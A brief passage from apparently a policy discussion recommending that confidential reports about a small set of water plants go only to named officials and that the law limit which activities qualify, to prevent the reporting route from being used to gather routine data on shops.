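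Only 40 businesses are involved, so anyone who saw the reports could probably work out which plants they described. The reports should therefore go to a few named officials, who would learn a customer's identity only after reviewers had confirmed a case. The law should also list the activities that qualify, so that officials cannot later use a reporting route meant for water plants to collect routine information about shops and their refunds.
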